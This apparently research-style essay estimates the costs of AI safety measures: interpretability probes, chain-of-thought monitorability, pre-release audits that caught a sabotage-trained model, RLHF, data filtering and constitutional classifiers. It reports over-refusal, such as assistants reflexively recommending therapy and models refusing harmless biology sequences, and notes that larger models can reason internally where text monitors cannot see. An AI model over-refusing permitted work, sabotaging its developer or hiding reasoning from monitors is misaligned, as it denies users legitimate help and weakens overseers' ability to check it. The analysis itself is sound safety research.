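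Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, gives a similar history. Different teams got different features from the same model, features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and lie detectors built from features generally did no better than simpler ones. The overview puts spending on the field at tens of millions of dollars. That is less than the $100 million that a k of 1.1 would add to a $1 billion training run, so the price of decoding was probably not the main obstacle. Developers lost interest because the features weren't useful enough.

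Some of the decoding may be unnecessary. In 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the usual evidence for superposition had been misread and that most neurons in large language models are organised around one central concept. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of these poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. If so, researchers could read most neurons directly, without paying for a separate dictionary. The compression argument for a high k would also be weaker, since a developer wouldn't have to pay to separate concepts that are already mostly separate.

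In *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work solid and important but in some ways overstated. He points out that the figures behind the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons aren't directly comparable. Requiring a neuron to have a main function with offshoots is also a looser standard than the single-weight test applied to weight-sparse models, which required a rule to predict where a weight matters and where it doesn't.

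### Probes in products

Probes have the clearest place in commercial products of any interpretability tool, and they are much simpler than autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies the activity at each token by a fixed list of weights and averages the results. If the average is above a threshold, the system can intervene. The model produces this activity anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

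Google uses probes of this kind to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that using a second language model of similar ability to monitor every conversation could double the cost of running the first. Their best probes detected misuse about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

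They also tried using the probe alone for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash processed only about 2% of requests.

Anthropic has found similar savings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange, and a second stage examines the suspicious ones with both a probe and a separate classifier. The system used about an eighth as much compute as a two-stage version without probes. Probes also picked up signals that the separate classifiers missed, so the combination was more robust than either alone. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic without letting it affect users.

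A probe in this work takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small classifier model. If the main model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOPs, the probe would add around 0.0002% to its compute. At both companies, interpretability has saved money on a safety measure, compared with monitoring by another language model.

Probes need labelled examples, and most of the difficulty is in making them work on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have raised the training cost more than tenfold, so the team designed probes that worked better on long prompts. The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

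Probes are also a very limited form of interpretability. A probe can recognise a request for a cyberattack, but it doesn't show how the model would plan one, and it can't detect a problem that nobody thought to label. The low cost of probes is therefore a poor guide to what developers would pay for the kind of understanding that OpenAI got from a circuit with nine connections.

### Audits before release

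Anthropic says it increasingly applies its interpretability methods to real models to find unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One method, the natural language autoencoder, trains Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. The company also covers interpretability in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Astral Codex Ten's list of techniques indirectly follows the list in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

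These methods support a broader audit for signs that a model is misaligned. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported a test in which the company's pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company. The model was an overt saboteur, which is presumably easier to find than one that hides its intentions.

An audit happens once per model, so its cost doesn't rise with the number of users. Its main costs are probably staff time and any delay to the release, which in Leike's scheme are a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. Both are harder for outsiders to see than compute. The audit may not delay the release at all if it runs alongside tests the developer would have done anyway.

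### Readable reasoning and the monitorability tax

Most frontier models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers train models to reason this way mainly because it improves the answers, so the readable text is a by-product. Keeping it readable is an interpretability cost only when the developer gives something up to do so.

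OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It then let the smaller models reason for longer so that it could compare models at equal capability. A smaller model could match a larger one run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads text can't see it.

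OpenAI calls the disadvantage of this exchange a "monitorability tax" and describes it in two ways. If the smaller model has to match the larger one's capability, the tax is the extra compute it uses to answer each query. If the developer would otherwise have used that compute to let the larger model think longer, the tax is the capability lost by using the smaller one, which OpenAI describes as small.

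The tax in compute is easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model a quarter of the size has to write six times as many tokens to do equally well. Each token takes a quarter of the compute, so the total is 6/4 = 1.5 times as much, a tax of 50%. If it wrote only four times as many tokens, there would be no tax, though the answer might take longer to arrive, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. The smaller model would also have been cheaper to train, but a developer that has already trained the larger one doesn't get that saving.

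A smaller model at high effort can replace a larger one at low effort, but it can't be expected to replace the largest model at its highest effort, even if the developer is willing to pay more. The developer would therefore have to accept lower capability in its most capable product, where monitoring matters most. The evidence is also limited, because OpenAI trained each size only once and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

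Further training may not add much to the tax at present. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, reinforcement learning made chains of thought easier to monitor at first and did not meaningfully reduce monitorability later. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds only a weak and inconsistent relationship between monitorability and capability. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the two moved in opposite directions on mathematics but together on code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions became highly monitorable but performed substantially worse. Making a model better can therefore produce readable reasoning as a side effect, but developers can't rely on it.

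Developers may already be giving up some capability or good behaviour by not penalising bad reasoning. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning doesn't punish the model for what it thinks in its chain of thought, which rules out an obvious way to correct that reasoning. How much this sacrifices is unknown. Monitoring also takes compute, since another model has to read the reasoning. OpenAI found that asking the model follow-up questions made it easier to monitor. These questions take more compute, but a developer could ask them only in cases that need closer inspection.

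*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes to avoid the trade-off by dividing a model into modules with separate capabilities. Only some modules would run for each token, as in a mixture of experts, and the paper suggests that the lower running costs alone might persuade developers to adopt the design. However, the design might need more parameters in total and extra labelling of the training data. The paper predicts these savings and added costs but does not measure them.

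OpenAI says that accepting the tax "may become necessary" as models improve and companies use them where more is at stake. But no frontier developer, including OpenAI, appears to have committed to serving a smaller, slower-thinking model to make monitoring easier.

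## Measured costs of safety training

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, safety training changes the model that customers use, so it can make the product worse. Developers have published measurements of this effect since 2021, some on much larger models than any designed to be interpretable. The extra compute has been small from the beginning. The loss of capability has ranged from nothing to half of a model's reasoning score, depending largely on the model's size and how carefully the developer trained it.

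### What RLHF cost when it was new

The most detailed early figures are for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model.

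For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the reinforcement learning took 60. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOPs.) Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so fine-tuning added about 1.8% to the pretraining compute, equivalent to a compute multiplier k of 1.018. This estimate covers the final training runs but excludes experiments and the contractors' pay.

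Leike, who helped lead the project, gave a broader estimate in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that included researchers, contractors and compute. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this cost was fixed, in that it would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, though developers of larger models have reason to hire larger alignment teams.

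OpenAI also got faster at aligning its models. It took about nine months to turn the pretrained GPT-3 into an aligned model, but by the time of the essay the company could do this in about three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike did not expect this to continue indefinitely, because once models do work that people struggle to judge, human ratings will no longer be enough and developers will need new methods and infrastructure.

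### The capability OpenAI lost and recovered

RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. The table gives scores for prompts that included a few worked examples. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP ask questions about a passage. The tests use different scales, but higher is better on all of them.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | 175 billion after RLHF | 175 billion after RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
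|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 36.0 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On three of the five tests, the RLHF model did no better than a GPT-3 model with less than 1% of its parameters. A developer who cared mainly about those tasks would have lost nearly all the benefit of the larger model.

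Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by continuing to train on GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning, using eight examples of it for every practice answer. Contractors liked the resulting model's answers about as much as before. The simpler remedy of penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't work on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the team made the penalty 100 times stronger than usual.

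OpenAI probably spent most of its fine-tuning compute on the successful remedy, which preserved abilities the model already had. The team used about 256,000 practice answers, which implies about 2 million examples of pretraining text. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the usual 6ND formula gives roughly 50 petaflop/s-days for the remedy, out of 60 for the whole reinforcement learning step. The remedy therefore used only about 1.4% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

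The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. The score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing in pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. The translation score fell from 38.9 to 24.2 and recovered to 34.3, slightly below that of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of the decline may reflect a change of style, because these tests compare an answer with a short reference text, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for a correct answer.

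Longer training also increased the loss in performance. When the team doubled the length of reinforcement learning for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, despite the added pretraining text. OpenAI's 2022 figures may therefore be poor predictors of the losses from much longer reinforcement learning runs.

### Larger models lost less

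Anthropic's early experiments suggested that the loss of capability mainly affected small models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest alignment measures did not reduce large models' performance and that their benefits increased with model size.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. They tested the models on general knowledge, science questions, reading and common sense. The small models scored much lower after RLHF, a loss the researchers call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before RLHF on questions with worked examples, and better on questions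 without them, except in trivia.

The same pattern appeared in programming. The team took models it had already fine-tuned on Python and gave them ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the feedback. Small models got worse at writing Python functions and large ones got better. The gain was modest, and putting a few good examples in the original code model's prompt worked slightly better.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of model size for two reasons. The contractors had mostly rated answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, so the smaller models had to learn from feedback on answers unlike their own. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. These are reasons to doubt how badly RLHF affects small models, but a frontier developer is more interested in its effect on large ones.

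Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who studied alignment only in small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. Someone who did so would have overestimated the performance loss from RLHF in large models, but underestimated the loss from the plain version of SoLU, which made neurons compete, because that loss grew with model size. The favourable trend for RLHF is therefore little reason to expect the same of interpretability.

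OpenAI later made a similar comparison on a frontier model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. Individual scores changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. The average is good evidence that RLHF caused no broad loss of knowledge, but it excludes written answers, which OpenAI considered hard to compare fairly because a model that follows instructions has an advantage.

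GPT-4 did become worse at judging its own reliability. Its confidence in an answer closely matched how often it was right before this stage of training, but clearly less well afterwards. The exam average doesn't show this loss, but a company that uses a model's confidence to decide when to call in a person would notice it.

### Did RLHF pay for itself?

These costs are not good evidence of what developers will give up for safety, because RLHF also greatly improved the product. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples to follow. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT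 made up facts in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

For the same amount of text, pretraining a 175-billion-parameter model takes about 135 times as much compute as pretraining one with 1.3 billion parameters. If performance is measured by contractors' preferences, RLHF therefore had a k below 0.01. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have adopted RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks, and Bai and colleagues saw little reason to release a model without such training.

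The objection is even stronger for InstructGPT, because its training included little that would now count as safety training. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when rating answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They allowed the model to carry out harmful requests. When they asked it to be as biased and offensive as possible, its average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when they asked it to be respectful, but not without that instruction.

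The 1.8% of extra compute therefore went toward a better product, so it is almost no evidence of how much compute OpenAI would have used for safety without that benefit. The same applies to most of Leike's 5–20%. Developers could have the same reason to adopt an interpretability method if it also made models more useful, but a weight-sparse model that needs 100 times the compute has no comparable appeal to customers.

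Some parts of safety training lack this kind of return. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't benefit the people who make them, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests too. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text makes the model less useful to some customers. A company may still benefit indirectly by avoiding scandals and lawsuits, but these measures are much closer to the sacrifice an interpretable model might require.

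Bai and colleagues found that refusal training can conflict with usefulness. They collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained preference models, their version of reward models, to predict them. A preference model trained on only one kind of rating did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less affected by the conflict. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

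Earlier in the project, many of the team's assistants had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Harmlessness training had noticeably reduced the assistants' usefulness, so the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts to recover it, which partly fixed the problem. This is a small piece of evidence about how much usefulness developers will give up for safety, but it is more relevant than the total cost of RLHF.

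### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contains a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contains longer reasoning.

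The results below are for s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from an ordinary model called Qwen-32B-instruct. The reasoning score averages the results of two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
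| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems, it went from 12 correct answers to 4. SafeChain harmed reasoning much less but left the model less safe than DirectRefusal did. The two took only 10 and 15 minutes of training on eight GPUs, so nearly all of the loss was in reasoning ability, not compute.

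Results for two other models show how much the effects of safety training depend on the match between the model and the examples. DeepSeek had distilled one of them from its R1 reasoning model. Training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only one point and reduced harmful answers from 51% to 42%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the loss was small because another DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the style was similar to the model's own. The other, LIMO32B, lost eight points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before the training.

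Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiments are too simple to support such a general conclusion. They fine-tuned each model for five passes on harmful requests alone, with no mathematics or science mixed in to preserve its reasoning, although OpenAI had shown in 2022 how much a similar precaution could help. DirectRefusal also trained the model on a thousand examples of thinking briefly and then stopping. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless questions with equally short thoughts might have done similar damage. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the loss in reasoning comes from safety and how much from an abrupt change in the way the model thinks.

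Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect. The SafeChain paper had reported that fine-tuning on its dataset could improve some reasoning scores, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests.

Later work has focused on reducing the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models give a poor trade-off, and proposes rewriting them to resemble what the model itself would produce. This is consistent with the small loss in the DeepSeek model. The paper also describes other remedies, including shortening the reasoning in the safety examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning.

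*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a method intended to make a model safer without reducing its general capability. The method teaches the model to think about safety, selects examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with several verifiable rewards. An earlier review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that the remedies available then had reduced the loss of capability but still left a slight one.

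A comparison of finished models suggests that good reasoning and safety can go together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, tested how well 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters resisted attempts to make them misbehave. The three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Nobody outside the companies knows how well these models would have reasoned without safety training, so the comparison can't show that the training didn't weaken their reasoning. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must lose most of its reasoning ability to become safe.

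### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text

Before pretraining, a developer can also remove text that would teach the model something dangerous. This filtering is a more useful comparison for interpretability by design, because developers must choose both before the most expensive stage of training begins.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without a filter on the training data meant to limit the models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. A program first flags documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as the names of pathogens. This step takes almost no computation and clears more than 90% of the text. A small language model then classifies the flagged documents to determine what to remove.

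Applying both stages of the filter throughout added 0.83% to the training compute, so k was about 1.008. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. For comparison, the concept layer in Steerling-8B adds an estimated 3.5% in arithmetic alone.

The filter's share of training compute should fall for larger models. About 70% of its 2.6 × 10^20 FLOPs went into building it, mostly to generate examples with a 70-billion-parameter model. The rest went into running it on the training text, which takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would need ten times the training compute, so the filter would add about 0.08%. This is close to the favourable case in which a safety or interpretability measure needs a fixed amount of compute. A frontier developer would have more text to filter and might want a more careful filter,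 but the filter's compute could grow a lot before it became a large share of the total.

The filters worked fairly well. They lowered accuracy from 36% to 24–27% on questions about the dangerous topics that models had to answer without seeing a list of choices. Guessing would give about 25%. The filtered models also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, outperforming safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt.

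O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. For each combination of filters, the table shows the average score on four general tests and the score on MMLU, the broadest of the four. "One-stage" means the researchers removed every document the word list flagged.

| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Average of four general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56.1% | 44.9% |
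| One-stage | One-stage | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| One-stage | Two-stage | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 57.4% | 43.9% |
| Two-stage | One-stage | 56.2% | 43.2% |

Three of the four filtered models have a higher average than the unfiltered one, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps. Nearly all of the best filtered model's advantage comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 7 points higher. Removing biology texts probably didn't cause that gap, which could easily come from differences between training runs. Such differences could also have hidden a real loss of about a point. Every filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

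The experiment may also understate two drawbacks of filtering. The one-stage filter removed 8.4% of the documents used in main pretraining, and the researchers replaced them by repeating some of the remaining text. A frontier developer already short of good text might find them harder to replace. The filtered model also lacks knowledge that has legitimate uses, and a virologist may need much of what the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model could give trusted users access to a separate database of this material, which would restore some of the lost value.

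Their models were also much less capable than frontier models, and they tested only one kind of dangerous knowledge. Other researchers got mixed results from filtering out toxic text, perhaps because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Developers therefore can't assume that a filter costing less than 1% will work for every safety problem.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining text, but none has said precisely what it removed or how much. The companies appear willing to accept the extra compute that filtering takes, but this is under 1%, so their willingness is weak evidence of how they would respond to a k of 1.5.

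### Why reinforcement learning can't all count as safety

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning as well as to align models. In its monitorability experiments, for example, OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. In 2022, it was reasonable to treat the reinforcement learning step as the alignment step, even though much of its benefit was commercial. If a company now reports that it used a large share of its compute for reinforcement learning, most of that may have gone towards capability.

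A training stage that a developer describes as alignment can have several aims. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek gave R1 a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless "while simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". The compute used in that round is therefore an upper limit on the compute used for harmlessness, which could be far lower.

Dividing the compute by type of prompt would only partly solve the problem. If, for example, 5% of the prompts in a run concerned dangerous requests and every prompt took the same compute, counting the whole run as safety training would overstate the compute used directly for safety by a factor of 20. Counting 5% would be closer, but it would miss any effect of those prompts on the model's other abilities. The experiments on reasoning models show that this effect can matter far more than the compute.

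A better method is to train the same model twice, with and without the safety examples, and compare the results. Bai and colleagues did something close to this in 2022, when they trained some assistants only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. People could provoke the purely helpful assistants into harmful behaviour far more easily. When crowdworkers compared the assistants' answers with those of professional writers, they preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's answers 56% of the time and the purely helpful assistant's 51% of the time. The researchers noted that this result did not fit well with their other ratings, so it is weak evidence that harmlessness training improved the answers, but it gives no sign that the training made them much worse.

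For a current frontier model, this comparison would need to cover difficult mathematics, science and long programming tasks, where a small loss of reasoning ability would be most visible. Both versions would also need the same total training compute. If the safer version scored lower, the developer could measure how much extra compute it needed to catch up, which would give a value of k directly comparable with those for interpretable models.

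## Running costs in deployed products: refusals, filters and restricted access

Most of the cost of safety training comes before a model's release, but filters and refusals cost the developer money for as long as the product is on sale. Restricted access does too, because the developer earns nothing from customers who can't get the model.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a request that sounds harmful but isn't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers measure this by giving a model many such requests and counting the refusals, often with a second language model as the judge. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as the judge. Because a simple count can miss partial refusals, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a scale from 1 to 5. A direct answer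 scores 1, a hedged answer that may omit key details scores 2, and a response that lectures the user or refuses even safe related requests scores 5.

Models now do well on the older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested each of six models on 7,664 prompts, 5,914 of them benign, from ten public test suites, and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal suites. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported very low rates of over-refusal in its own Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. However, it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude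 models, so some of its helpfulness may have made it less safe.

Refusals are still common in some specialised work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models handled biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

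Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence, but it also flagged none of the toxins. Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Most of Sonnet 5's refusals of harmless sequences therefore added very little protection. They happened because the model was poor at telling harmless sequences from toxins, and a developer can improve that without making the model much less safe.

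OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had some of the best safety results in the Huawei comparison, but they can be useless for a legitimate job. *GMP* (2026) tested models on content moderation by having them judge posts that might break a platform's rules. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model failed to respond to over 90% of items, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Most of the failures were empty responses, some of which may have had a technical cause. Whatever the cause, a company that wanted a cheap moderator would have had to choose another model.

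Differences between companies are harder to interpret. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) introduced RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that frontier models typically refuse. A higher score generally means fewer refusals. Grok 4 scored 51.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2, Claude Opus 4.1 15.4 and GPT-5 11.3. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o (17.7), so newer models don't always refuse less. But a developer might want its model to refuse some of these prompts, and the top score, 57.1, went to Hermes 4, whose developers wrote the test. Still, competing companies had settled on very different levels of refusal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused far more than xAI's Grok 4, and both companies have remained among the leading ones.

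### Constitutional classifiers

Developers also put separate filters around their models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for a system called constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one additional language model checks each prompt. Another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. The "constitution" lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, and the researchers train the classifiers on them.

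A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that reach a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues designed an early prototype mainly for protection, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which they considered impractical. For the next version, they added many more kinds of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

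The improved system blocked 95% of a large set of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. It used 23.7% more compute to run and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When the list also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

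An extra 23.7% is a large increase in the compute needed to run a model. It is equivalent to a k of about 1.24 if running the model takes as much compute as training it, and about 2.2 if running takes five times as much. Sharma and colleagues considered the system practical. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that its compute and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. This is unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer found a safety measure's drawbacks uncomfortable, even when the measure protected against weapons of mass destruction.

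#### What made the cost fall

The earlier classifiers could miss harm that was apparent only from the question and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced them with a single classifier that reads both, which used 50% more compute.

They then had a smaller classifier screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier doesn't refuse requests itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying customers. In the final system, a probe on the main model's internal activity replaces the smaller classifier.

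If checking all traffic with the larger classifier takes 100 units of compute, checking it first with the smaller classifier takes about 33. The smaller classifier passes on roughly 10% of the traffic to the larger one, which adds 10 units, for a total of 43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, for a total of about 5.5 units, an eighth of the smaller classifier's total. Newer classifier models and more efficient software had already cut the compute for a full check by a factor of three.

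| System | Compute (earlier design = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The cost therefore fell without an obvious loss of protection, although the last figure for weaknesses comes from one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The team's headline figure is a 40-fold saving over the most expensive design in the table. The saving over the earlier design is about 29-fold.

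Anthropic's redesign itself reduced refusals by about a third, less than the 87% reported in the company's public account of the work. The 87% figure compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries with the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The team's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

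Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4's traffic. The same conversion gives a k of 1.01 to 1.05. In about a year, the running cost fell from potentially as much as a whole training run to an almost negligible amount.

Models that are interpretable by design can't save compute in this way. The classifiers came to use less compute because about 95% of traffic is so clearly harmless that it never needs the heavier check. A weight-sparse model has to process every token with the same constrained network, whether or not anyone wants to examine the result. Post-hoc interpretation could save compute much as the classifiers do, because a developer could run a detailed analysis only on exchanges that a lightweight probe had flagged.

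### Broader filters on a stronger model

The filters' burden on customers grew again in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, its first "Mythos class" model for general use. New classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said at launch that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and that the system would notify users when this happened. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

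This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries, since one session can contain many queries. But the new filters clearly cover far more. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic knew that the filters were too broad. It said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and that it would narrow them later. In Leike's terms, it accepted a performance tax to reduce the time-to-deployment tax. It could have waited for better classifiers, so the choice suggests that it cared more about releasing Fable soon than about avoiding false alarms.

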